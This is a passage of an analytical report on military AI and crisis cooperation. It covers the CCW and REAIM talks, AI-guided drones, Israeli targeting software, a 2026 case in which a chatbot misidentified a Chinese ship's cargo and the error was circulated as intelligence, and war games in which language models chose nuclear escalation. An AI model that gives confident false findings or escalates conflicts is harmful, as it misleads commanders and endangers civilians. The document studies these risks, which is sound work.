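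American diplomats said the 2025 resolution risked starting a global regime for "centralized control over a critical technology" (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The resolution's main practical step was a three-day meeting in Geneva to exchange views. The meeting would have constrained nobody, so the United States was evidently objecting to where such talks might lead.

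The nuclear resolution called for human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. France, Britain and the United States voted against it, as did Russia, Israel and North Korea, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Yet in 2022 the three Western governments had promised to keep people in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. The resolution covers much more than that decision, which may partly explain their votes. A vote against such a resolution is weak evidence that a government plans to give up human control.

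Many governments believe something close to the claim that weaker international cooperation on AI makes unilateral military use more likely. In committee, 156 states backed the 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons, which expressed concern that such weapons could cause miscalculation and lower the threshold for conflict (Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). The vote shows what diplomats fear, but they had no more evidence for the claim than anyone else.

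### What the Geneva conference decided

While REAIM was losing support, the CCW talks on autonomous weapons made a little progress. On 5 September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). But American and Russian delegates had spent about 15 hours amending the draft. They removed a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike, according to the Ukrainian news agency RBC-Ukraine.

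The CCW's members then met in Geneva from 16 November for a review conference, which they hold every five years. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted to negotiate a binding treaty within a year. Early in the week, a clear majority supported a more cautious proposal for a binding protocol by 2028.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal's wording weakened. By Thursday evening, delegates had put all its operative parts in brackets to show that they had not agreed on them. On Friday the "protocol" became a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to define, and later an "instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text still said that states would "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia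 objected to both phrases, and they were removed by 3:30. The members finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". A group of experts will work on it for two years and recommend whether it should be legally binding.

Russia did the most to prevent a treaty mandate. It objected to the agenda on the first day and kept out observers, including the European Union. It argues that existing humanitarian law covers autonomous weapons. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Løvold, who wants a treaty, holds the two countries jointly responsible for the outcome. Diplomats told The Guardian, however, that the Americans were looking for a text everyone could accept, while the Russians were deliberately obstructing the talks. These accounts are compatible, because a government may prefer weak rules and still want the meeting to succeed.

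Two EU diplomats told Politico that several American allies also resisted binding rules, including Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026). In this account, France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany wanted an "international instrument". The Guardian counted both among the states that wanted a non-binding agreement, according to *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a report by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3. In the same report, China and Ukraine support a new protocol or are open to one. China may give up little by taking this position, because in earlier talks it proposed banning only weapons that meet a narrow set of conditions, such as being impossible to switch off once launched.

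These disagreements mattered because the CCW decides by consensus. Any of its 128 members can block a decision, so the around 100 states in favour of binding rules could not outvote Russia. The CCW has produced no new weapons law in thirty years. States that wanted to ban cluster munitions negotiated outside it and concluded their own treaty in 2008. States could do the same for autonomous weapons, but Russia, the United States and Israel would probably not join, and their conduct in a crisis matters most to the question of unilateral use.

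After more than ten years of discussion, the members promised to produce something, and the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, stressed that it might still be binding. She called the result a "significant achievement", and the conference's Swiss president agreed. Anews, a Turkish outlet, reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross said "an opportunity has been missed".

The Red Cross is more accurate about what the decision will change by 2028, because the same states must agree again before any rule binds them, and Russia has given no sign that it will. Nakamitsu's reading of the process is fair, because the members now have a deadline and a text to work on. The decision makes little difference so far to the claim about crises, because it does not commit any government to warn or consult another, or even to hold back while the experts work.

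### Commitments and conduct in five countries

The table lists what five governments endorsed and the best-documented AI systems they have fielded. The evidence is uneven. For example, officials have publicly described some of the American software, but most of what outsiders know about the Russian drone comes from Ukraine.

| State | Endorsements and votes | What it fielded | When |
|---|---|---|---|
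| United States | Endorsed REAIM in 2023 and 2024 and led the Political Declaration; declined REAIM in 2026; voted against three UN texts in 2025 | Maven, software that helps find targets | Air strikes in the Middle East by February 2024; AI targeting in Iran in 2026 |
| China | Endorsed REAIM in 2023 only; abstained on autonomous weapons at the UN in 2024 and 2025 | Uncrewed combat aircraft and armed ground robots on parade; no confirmed use of AI in combat | September 2025 |
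| Russia | No REAIM document; voted against all the UN texts in the table above | V2U attack drone, which Ukraine says can choose its own targets | By mid-2025 |
| Ukraine | Endorsed REAIM in 2026; abstained on autonomous weapons at the UN in 2024 | Attack drones that follow a target on their own after a pilot selects it | Small numbers in 2023, many more from 2024 |
| Israel | Attended REAIM in 2023 without signing; abstained on autonomous weapons in 2024; voted against three UN texts in 2025 | Gospel and, reportedly, Lavender, software that suggests targets | In Gaza from 2021 and 2023 |

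The American and Israeli systems are decision-support systems. The V2U may be an autonomous weapon, if Ukrainian military intelligence is right about it. The Ukrainians examined the computers in captured examples, so they have good evidence of what the drone could do, but not of how often Russian troops let it choose targets. China's parade is even weaker evidence, since an aircraft on a trailer may be a prototype and may depend entirely on a remote pilot.

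### Why jamming made onboard guidance valuable

Most of the small attack drones in Ukraine carry a camera that sends video to a pilot, who steers by radio. A jammer drowns out the pilot's signal with noise on the same frequencies. It has a large advantage in the last seconds of an attack, because a radio signal's strength falls with the square of distance. Suppose the pilot's transmitter is 5 km from the drone and an equally powerful jammer sits on the target, 100 metres away. The pilot is 50 times as far away, so at the drone's antenna the jammer's signal is 50², or 2,500, times as strong. Hills, better antennas and radios that hop between frequencies change the number, but the link still tends to fail in those last seconds. The drone also loses contact as it drops behind trees or buildings.

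Onboard guidance bridges this gap. While the link still works, the pilot marks a vehicle on the screen. A small computer on the drone stores what the vehicle looks like, finds it in each new frame and steers to keep it centred. If the link then fails, the drone keeps steering toward the vehicle. It can lose the target in smoke or when the vehicle turns and looks different, and it can follow something else that resembles the target.

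The arithmetic below uses invented numbers to show why the value of guidance depends on jamming. A plain drone costs $500 and hits 60 per cent of the time if the pilot's link holds. Guidance adds $200 to the cost. When a link breaks, the pilot has already marked the target in two cases out of three, and half of those drones hit.

| In 100 attacks | Hits without guidance | Cost per hit | Hits with guidance | Cost per hit |
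|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light jamming: 10 links break | 54 | $930 | 57 | $1,220 |
| Heavy jamming: 75 links break | 15 | $3,330 | 40 | $1,750 |

The guidance is a waste of money under light jamming, but nearly halves the cost of a hit under heavy jamming. The gain may be larger. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Washington think tank CSIS, reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised success rates from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. Such figures usually come from the people who build and fly the drones, who may overstate them, but even half that gain would justify the purchase.

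This fits the military-need explanation. The gain from acting depends on Russia continuing to jam, which no declaration restricts, and not on whether Russia puts AI in its own drones. In the formula from the first section, that gain exceeds the cost.

Military need, though, explains the demand for drones that resist jamming better than it explains the demand for autonomy. From 2024 both armies also flew drones controlled through a thin optical fibre, which jammers cannot block. The pilot keeps control until impact, but the spool is heavy and limits the range, and the fibre can snag or break. Ukraine uses both fibre-optic and autonomous drones. A government that cared strongly about keeping a person in control could rely more on fibre and accept some military disadvantage. Declarations might influence such a choice, but there is no public evidence that they did.

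### How Ukraine fields it

Ukraine was already using AI-enabled drones when it endorsed REAIM's Pathways to Action in February 2026, in the fourth year of the full-scale war, so the endorsement cannot have shaped its decision to field them. It had endorsed nothing at REAIM before then and did not attend the 2023 summit. In autumn 2023, the Ukrainian company Saker said its drones had already attacked targets without a human operator, though only on a small scale. By late 2024, officials were describing dozens of Ukrainian AI systems for drones.

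The usual practice fits the principle of human responsibility fairly well. A pilot chooses the target and commits the drone, and the software only completes the attack. The drone is not fully autonomous by the definition used here, because it does not select its target. But human control includes the ability to stop an attack, and the pilot loses it when the link fails. After that, nobody can call the drone off if a civilian car pulls up beside the marked vehicle in the last few seconds.

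RBC-Ukraine reports that operators increasingly give tasks to a group of drones instead of flying each one. Manufacturers expect reconnaissance drones to fly without an operator but think a person will still decide on strikes. They may be right, partly because Russia and Ukraine use many of the same Soviet-designed vehicles, and software that confuses one side's vehicles with the other's will attack its own side. The preference for a human decision may therefore come more from unreliable recognition software than from any pledge, and if so, it could fade as the software improves.

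The principle of thorough testing fits wartime practice in Ukraine less well. Ukrainian units get guidance modules from many small firms, which revise them within weeks as Russian jamming changes. A module that spent a year in trials would be out of date when it arrived, so much of the testing happens at the front, which would look careless in peacetime.

More cooperation would probably have changed little. A binding rule that a person must be able to stop every attack would favor the side with the stronger jammers, because jamming would bring down the drones that obeyed the rule but not the others. Ukraine would also need to know that Russia was obeying the rule. It could examine captured drones, but other Russian drones might run different software. A rule that a person must choose each target would suit Ukraine better, since most of its drones already comply, and this may be one reason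 it was open to a protocol in Geneva.

### Israel's reported targeting systems

In November 2023 the Israeli army acknowledged on its website that it used software called the Gospel to help find targets in Gaza. It said the system produced targets quickly for analysts to examine. Aviv Kochavi, who led the army until January 2023, said a system it activated during the fighting of May 2021 generated 100 targets a day, compared with about 50 a year previously.

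The army disputes accounts of a second system, Lavender. In April 2024 +972 Magazine, an Israeli and Palestinian outlet, published an investigation drawing on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender scored people by how likely they were to be militants and had at one point marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians. Some said they had spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike, often just to check that the target was a man. The army replied that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It said the system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

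In both accounts, analysts consulted a database, but the accounts differ on whether it ranked people and how carefully anyone checked the results. Six officers are a fair number of witnesses, and their testimony is detailed, but they were anonymous and may have seen only part of the process. The army has obvious reasons to deny what they said and has not opened the system to outside examination. The safest conclusion is that AI greatly increased the number of targets and that the quality of human control remains in doubt.

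Gaza fits the claim poorly because Hamas is not a state and Israel would hardly have warned it of strikes. Iran fits the definition of unilateral use better. In February 2026, a joint American and Israeli strike killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Pearson's *Military AI and the limits of multilateralism* treats this as an example of AI in war, but its evidence is that the strike reportedly relied on high-resolution intelligence and real-time analysis of his location, which does not have to involve AI. The wider campaign is a clearer example. According to Antena 3, Israel and the United States used AI targeting systems for tens of thousands of strikes in Gaza and Iran, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in Iran on the first day.

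### Which came first

American policy on AI diplomacy changed after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. Because an election caused the change, it comes close to a test that could separate the claim from rival explanations. In early 2024, when the United States was leading that diplomacy, its forces were already using AI to help find targets. In 2026, weeks after declining to endorse the REAIM document, the United States used AI on a much larger scale against Iran.

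The increase is consistent with the claim, but the war in Iran was also far bigger than the strikes of 2024, and the software had been developed for two more years. The same administration decided both to step back from the talks and to go to war. Endorsing the document would not have required US forces to warn Iran or strike fewer targets.

Endorsement does not predict restraint among these five countries. The United States used AI targeting both while it was an endorser and after it stopped. Ukraine endorsed the 2026 document and deploys AI-guided drones in large numbers. China endorsed neither of the last two documents and has no confirmed use of AI in combat. China was not at war, which explains the difference. This also limits what we can learn from the comparison about crises, in which leaders are still deciding whether to fight. A declaration might have more influence on a government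 that has not yet begun fighting, but no case here tests that.

Since deployment came first, it may have contributed to the loss of cooperation. The best evidence is the amendments of September 2026, in which two governments with AI targeting or AI-guided drones in service removed the sentence that would have required a person to check what the software found. A month before the Geneva conference, the Pentagon had also set up an Autonomous Warfare Command, which binding rules might have restricted.

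Ukraine does not fit this pattern. It may depend on AI-guided drones more than any other country, yet it endorsed the REAIM document and was open to a protocol in Geneva, while Russia, which faces similar jamming, blocked one. Ukraine has good reason to stay on the side of European governments that want rules because it relies on them for weapons and money, and Russia has no such backers.

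## Two Chinese ships wrongly suspected by the United States: 1993 and 2026

In the spring of 2026, during its war with Iran, the United States prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report wrongly described its cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Shortly before the boarding, officials discovered that an analyst had produced the report with a chatbot. In 1993, the United States had wrongly suspected another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. That dispute lasted six weeks and ended with an agreed inspection in a Saudi port.

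If the claim is right, contact with Beijing should make such mistakes less dangerous. In 1993 the two governments talked from the beginning, but American officials did not believe China's denials and accepted they were wrong only after inspectors searched the ship. In 2026 an internal check stopped the operation, and no account mentions contact with China. Both cases suggest that checking the suspicion matters more than talking to China, although the 1993 inspection was itself a form of cooperation.

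### From a cargo list to a boarding party

CNN first reported the story on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). Other outlets relayed it within hours, and Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* gives one of the fullest accounts of the mistake. Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii, had obtained intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about it. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it.

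The second step may have done as much harm as the first. An officer who saw the answer in a chat window might have treated it as a guess. But military decision-makers are used to relying on reports in the standard format, and this one apparently did not make clear how the analyst had reached the conclusion.

CNN's account rests on unnamed sources, and not all of them described every detail. According to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*, four people said the military moved to intercept the ship, two said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said aircraft were already in the air. A Taiwanese report, 聯合新聞網's *AI誤判中國船載核武計畫零件！美軍一度要攔截*, says that one person described both the boarding party and the aircraft. The most quoted remark, that the AI-generated report "almost started a war", comes from a single source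 and is a guess about how China would have reacted, so it is weaker evidence than the description of the preparations.

Several basic facts are still unknown:

- CNN could not find out what the ship was actually carrying.
- It also could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. A former senior official told CNN that the internal tools are mostly copies of commercial ones, so the difference may not matter much.
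- Accounts differ on the destination. The Times of Israel's *US nearly raided Chinese ship after AI falsely flagged ‘nuclear’ cargo* has the supposed nuclear parts going to Iran, as does 环球时报's *CNN爆料：美军被AI误导，险些冲上中国船只* (2026), an article from the Chinese-language Global Times. But NDTV's *How A Faulty AI Report "Almost Started A War" Between US, China* notes that CNN did not specify where the ship was bound. Iran is a natural guess, given the war, and the other two outlets may simply have made it.
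- Nobody has published the ship's name or flag. A Chinese company's ship may be registered in another country, which would affect whose permission the United States needed to board it.

We also don't know why officials looked at the report again. If a rule required them to trace its sources before any boarding, the system worked, though late, but if they looked again only because one officer happened to be suspicious, it nearly failed.

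The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN, and neither appears to have confirmed or denied the story since. Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked for inspectors general to investigate, according to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*. Their letter cites "a public report" of the aborted operation, so it is not independent confirmation. The senators, who have senior roles on the committees that oversee intelligence and the armed forces, evidently found the story plausible enough to act on.

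### How ordinary such tools had become

The analyst's use of AI was probably not unusual. The Pentagon had launched the GenAI.mil platform and promised it would help staff "conduct deep research, format documents" and analyse images, according to The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report*. The analyst used AI for both research and formatting, though nobody has shown that the tool was GenAI.mil. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had announced a strategy to spread AI through the whole department. In April the CIA's deputy director disclosed that the agency had produced an intelligence report without human involvement, according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026).

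American forces also used AI to choose targets in Iran. Their main system was Maven, the targeting software they had used in 2024 in the Middle East, where Central Command (CENTCOM) runs American operations. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) stresses that Claude, a chatbot made by the American company Anthropic, was only one part of this much larger system.

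Published figures for the first day of the war don't quite match. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets. Air Force Times, citing The Washington Post, reports that the software generated hundreds of strike coordinates and helped American forces hit more than 1,000 targets. If the lower figure is right, many of the targets must have come from elsewhere, presumably from lists analysts prepared before the war.

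The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that the White House later counted more than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days. That is about 340 a day. The count does not show how many of those targets AI proposed or how long anyone spent checking each one.

Officials presented this use of AI as an advantage. Hegseth said the military was using "every tool of AI" against Iran. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, acknowledged the use of "a variety of advanced AI tools" and insisted that humans approved the strikes, according to *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news.

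The U.S. government kept using Claude during a dispute with its maker, Anthropic. *AI on the battlefield* (Desmarais, 2026) explains that Anthropic had refused to remove restrictions on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon cancelled its contract and turned to OpenAI. President Trump announced that the government would stop using Anthropic's tools. Within hours, American forces used them in the attack on Iran, according to The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026). Commanders evidently could not or did not want to remove the software just before a war.

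The most heated dispute is over a strike on 28 February that destroyed a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed more than 170 people, mostly pupils. The senators' letter mentions reports that an AI targeting platform had relied on outdated data. Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* instead blame the people who build target lists, who had missed changes in satellite images and public information about the school. The Decoder describes an analyst who noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool not linked to the official target database.

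These accounts are partly compatible, because software that works from an old database repeats the mistakes people left in it. Semafor's sources are probably right that the original error was human. But a planner could still have caught it by checking the target against current information, as somebody did in time in the ship's case. Air Force Times reports that investigators were asking, among other things, whether anyone had checked this target.

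China was already complaining about American military AI that spring. In March its defence ministry spokesman, Jiang Bin, responded to the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted access to AI companies' technology by warning against "allowing AI to excessively affect war decisions", according to TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits*. This public criticism gave American officers no practical way to ask Beijing about a cargo.

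### The *Yinhe*, July to September 1993

The *Yinhe* was a container ship belonging to China's state shipping company, COSCO. The United States accused it of carrying thiodiglycol, which can be made into mustard gas, and thionyl chloride, which can be used to make mustard gas and nerve agents. Both chemicals also have ordinary industrial uses.

| Date in 1993 | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 July | American diplomats tell China that the ship is taking the chemicals to Iran and ask China to act |
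| Early August | China says it has investigated and found no such cargo; the ship halts in international waters near the Strait of Hormuz |
| Late August | The ship enters the Saudi port of Dammam for inspection |
| 4 September | Chinese, Saudi and American representatives sign a report that neither chemical is on board |

Washington and Beijing had poor relations but could still communicate. The United States had suspended most high-level military contacts after the Chinese government crushed the Tiananmen protests in 1989, and the two presidents had no hotline until 1998. But both countries' embassies were open, and diplomats argued about the ship for weeks. President Jiang Zemin personally backed China's denial.

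China also offered facts that Washington could check. American officials believed the *Yinhe* had left the Chinese port of Dalian for Bandar Abbas in Iran. Chinese officials said that it had not called at Dalian and that its scheduled stops in the Gulf were Dubai, Dammam and Kuwait. A mistake about the route should have made the Americans less sure of the cargo. But they could still suspect that the chemicals would go on to Iran from Dubai.

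American officials also had doubts because they believed China had helped Pakistan acquire missiles, which China denied. In late August, before the ship had been inspected, the United States imposed sanctions over the missiles. Meanwhile, American ships and aircraft watched the *Yinhe*, and American diplomats pressed Gulf governments not to let it unload.

The inspection in Dammam was improvised because no international inspectorate existed yet. Governments had signed the Chemical Weapons Convention that January, but it did not enter into force until 1997. Chinese and Saudi officials did the searching, and American experts advised them. According to Chinese accounts, the inspectors searched the suspect containers first, found nothing, and then searched the rest because the Americans insisted.

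Washington accepted the result but did not meet China's demands for an apology and compensation. The State Department's spokesman said the United States had acted in good faith on intelligence from several sources, all of which had proved wrong. This made the insult worse for China. An American mistake had held up one of its merchant ships for about a month, and China had been unable to protect it.

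Chinese officials and newspapers still bring up the *Yinhe* as an example of American bullying. According to a popular story, the United States cut off the ship's satellite navigation signal, which helped persuade China to build its own system, Beidou. The story is hard to confirm, and China's armed forces would have wanted an independent system anyway. The incident gave Chinese officials a reason to distrust later American claims based on secret intelligence, but dialogue continued, and Jiang met President Bill Clinton in Seattle that November.

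### Why one error took six weeks to correct

Both cases involve a Chinese ship, a suspicion about banned weapons and a connection to Iran, but they differ at almost every step.

| Step | *Yinhe*, 1993 | Unnamed ship, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the error | Several intelligence sources, still largely secret | A chatbot's reading of cargo intelligence |
| Time available | Six weeks from complaint to result | Unknown; officials found the error shortly before boarding |
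| Contact with Beijing | From the start, through diplomats | None reported |
| American action | Followed the ship and pressed ports to turn it away | Prepared a boarding party and, by two accounts, launched aircraft |
| What ended it | An agreed inspection | A closer reading of the report |
| Effect on the ship | About a month's delay | None known |

According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, the second ship continued its commercial voyage. Its crew may never have known about the plan to board it.

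American officials corrected the chatbot's mistake in 2026 much faster than the mistake in 1993, even though they had far more time in 1993. This is probably because the chatbot had misinterpreted the intelligence it used. Once officials traced the claim to the chatbot, they could reread that intelligence and see that it did not support the conclusion. In 1993 the intelligence itself was wrong, and several sources agreed with each other, so rereading the reports would only have made officials more confident. They needed new information from outside their files, which came from the ship's containers.

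This difference makes internal checking look less reliable than the 2026 case alone suggests. If a chatbot invents a cargo, a careful reader can see that the evidence doesn't support the conclusion, but the same reader would find nothing wrong with an accurate summary of a forged manifest. Rivals could also plant false documents for such systems to find. The *Yinhe* case is a better guide to errors caused by false documents, and governments may need something like the inspection at Dammam to catch them.

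AI may also weaken internal checking over time. The Indian Express's *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* reports that some intelligence officials told CNN the tools put pressure on analysts to produce and share reports faster. According to the Taiwanese account, older officials also worry that young analysts trust the tools too readily. One source said similar errors had appeared elsewhere in the intelligence agencies. These claims come from critics of how the agencies are adopting AI, and nobody has published an error rate for analysts with and without chatbots. The pressure on analysts sounds plausible because managers may be tempted to ask for twice as many reports when each takes half as long to write.

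### Whether a call to Beijing would have helped

If the Americans had telephoned Beijing before the boarding to ask about the cargo, China would almost certainly have denied shipping parts for nuclear weapons. The denial would have been true but weak evidence, as an American denial would have been during the Soviet satellite alarm of 1983.

Bayes' rule shows how little such a denial should change the odds that a suspicion is right. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the chance of seeing the evidence if the suspicion is right, divided by the chance of seeing it if the suspicion is wrong. The numbers below are invented and assume that the false report made commanders 80 per cent sure that their suspicion about the cargo was right, or odds of 4 to 1.

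| What commanders learn | Chance if the suspicion is right | Chance if it is wrong | How sure they are afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing denies it | 95% | 100% | 79% |
| Beijing offers an inspection | 20% | 90% | 47% |
| Checkers find only a chatbot's answer behind the claim | 10% | 95% | 30% |
| Inspectors search the cargo and find nothing | 1% | 100% | 4% |

A denial hardly changes the commanders' minds. An offer of inspection does more, because a guilty government would have more to lose by making it. In this example, the internal check matters more than anything Beijing could say over the telephone, and only an inspection settles the matter. The *Yinhe* case fits this order fairly well, since China's denials achieved little and American officials backed down after the search.

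The third row depends on checkers finding a chatbot behind the claim. If they had traced the 2026 report to several independent sources, as American officials thought they could in 1993, they would have become more certain of the false claim. Beijing's offer of an inspection would then have been the better chance of correcting the mistake.

Calling first could also have let the crew throw the cargo overboard or change course, and a special operations unit would not normally warn its target. The United States gave up surprise in 1993 because it wanted China to stop the ship itself. During a war with Iran, it may have been less willing to wait.

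A 2004 agreement between the United States and Liberia, where many foreign companies register their ships, lets the two governments consult quickly about suspect vessels. If American forces ask to board a Liberian ship suspected of carrying weapons of mass destruction, Liberia has two hours to answer. If it does not answer, they may board. China has no such agreement with the United States. An agreement might have forced American officers to state their evidence to another government, which could have prompted the same closer reading a little earlier. But after the *Yinhe*, China would be unlikely to let silence count as permission.

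A channel reserved for AI incidents, such as the one the two governments agreed on a week after CNN's story, is also useful only once officials know that AI is involved. In this case, commanders did not learn that until officials examined the report, and by then they knew the claim was false and could simply cancel the boarding. An ordinary naval or diplomatic line would have been more useful before then, because officers can ask about a ship without knowing how an analyst reached a conclusion.

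Contact between the two governments would have mattered most if the boarding had gone ahead. China has kept warships in the Gulf of Aden since 2008 to protect shipping, and a Chinese captain who heard that armed men were boarding a merchant ship might have sailed towards it. Washington could have used a direct line to explain what the boarding party was looking for, and to admit the mistake once it found nothing. But China might not have answered. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

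*False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), an article in the English-language Global Times, presents the incident as a reason for the two countries to work together on AI safety. But one of the experts it quotes, Shen Yi of Fudan University, says the danger is putting speed ahead of verification. He means checking one's own information, which the Pentagon can improve without Chinese help. The Chinese-language 环球时报 also reports internet users' view that the Americans were blaming AI for old weaknesses in their intelligence. As examples, it cites the false reports of Iraqi weapons before the 2003 invasion and the American bombing of a medicine factory in Sudan in 1998. It does not mention the *Yinhe*, the closest parallel.

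Shared rules might have helped more than a telephone line. A useful rule would require analysts to mark AI-generated findings and have someone trace them to their sources before forces act. This would be more useful than requiring a person to approve any use of force, which would not have been enough because people were involved at every stage. An analyst asked the question, officers read the report, and commanders prepared the boarding. The United States could adopt the rule on AI-generated findings alone. The Maritime Executive reports that the US armed forces have no standard joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes in choosing targets.

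### What two near misses leave out

The 2026 incident fits the definition of unilateral military AI deployment used here, because American forces began preparations based on an AI product without telling China. But commanders did not decide to use AI against China, and apparently did not know that they were relying on it. In the formula from the first section, the false report raised B, the apparent gain from acting, but did not affect p, the fear that a rival will strike first. Crisis communication mainly affects p, so it was poorly suited to this case.

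Neither ship was at the centre of a crisis between the United States and China. In 1993 nobody expected a war over the *Yinhe*, and in 2026 the United States was fighting Iran. A similar report about a Chinese ship near Taiwan, with both navies on alert, might leave no time to recheck it and would give each side more reason to expect the worst. These two cases cannot show whether officials would check as carefully in that situation, or whether a call would matter more.

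The United States was also wrong in both cases. It has sometimes been right about suspicious cargoes, and a fair test of consultation would have to include those cases, in which warning the ship's government might have let the weapons through. Two cases more than thirty years apart also cannot show that AI makes such errors more common, and American intelligence made the first error without AI.

We know about the second ship only because several people talked to CNN. Other false reports may have led to operations that officials cancelled and kept secret. A completed boarding of a Chinese ship is harder to hide, because Beijing would probably protest as loudly as it did in 1993.

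The mistakes officials catch may also be unrepresentative. Someone may have insisted on rereading the intelligence only because boarding a Chinese ship is so risky. If so, China's power to retaliate did more to prevent the mistake than any form of cooperation, and a ship from a weaker country might not have been protected.

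## War games and experiments on AI in crises

In a war game, players act as governments or commanders in an invented conflict. Researchers can run the same crisis with and without a communication channel and compare the results, which they can't do with real events such as the Cuban missile crisis or the *Yinhe* dispute. Only one of the studies discussed here made this comparison, and its players were language models, the software behind chatbots. War broke out less often when the players could send messages, which supports the claim, but the difference appeared before any player had read a message. None of the studies tested the effect of a verified limit or a shared rule.

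### What human players did with autonomy settings

In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), RAND described a war game in which players used AI and autonomous systems. The speed of these systems led to unintended escalation. Players also changed how autonomous their systems were to show the other side their resolve.

A player who does this wants the rival to notice, much as Johnson did when he moved the Sixth Fleet in 1967. A hotline could carry the same message without the risk, but the rival can more easily doubt a message when the sender risks nothing by sending it. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites a 2025 survey experiment by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that automated systems can make nuclear threats more credible because they reduce human control. If leaders think the same way, some will use better communication channels to tell rivals that they have automated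 their weapons.

RAND calls its report exploratory. A single game has no comparison group, so it cannot show whether players with better contact would have left the settings alone. Schwartz and Horowitz's experiment concerned automation, not contact between rivals. Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg noted in *Algorithms and Influence* (2022) that relatively little research had explored whether and how AI affects military decisions. In a useful experiment, researchers would tell officials that a rival's AI had fired by mistake, and vary whether the rival had called to say so. A quick explanation might prevent retaliation, or officials might take it for a trick.

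### Early games between language models

In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested five language models in simulations with eight invented countries. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that each simulation lasted 14 days and began with a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack. The models chose from 27 actions, and all five escalated at first. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) adds that peaceful actions were still more common than escalation. Violent or nuclear actions were rare, though most of the models took some. Sending a message was one of the available actions, so the study did not compare crises with and without a communication channel.

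The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a fictional US–China crisis. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) quotes their finding that the models' responses "can be more aggressive" and that changes in the scenario significantly affected those responses. Payne summarizes the result more strongly, saying that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts. The study is unusually useful because it included people, but it did not test a channel either.

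### Payne's nuclear crises

Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games as the leaders of two nuclear powers, loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. Each model played each of the others six times and itself once. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's move, announced what it intended to do and how it would respond if the rival went further, and then chose one of 30 actions, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The announcements did not have to be true. Both sides moved at the same time and saw each other's announcements only on the next turn.

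At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached a given level.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use or higher | Threat of strategic nuclear attack or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

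GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because the simulation randomly made its chosen action more violent. No model chose one of the eight concessions on the list. After a nuclear-level move, a category that included threats, the rival de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

The game's rules partly explain these figures. The side that chose the more violent action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. A model playing to win therefore had a reason to escalate, regardless of what it had learned about nuclear weapons in training.

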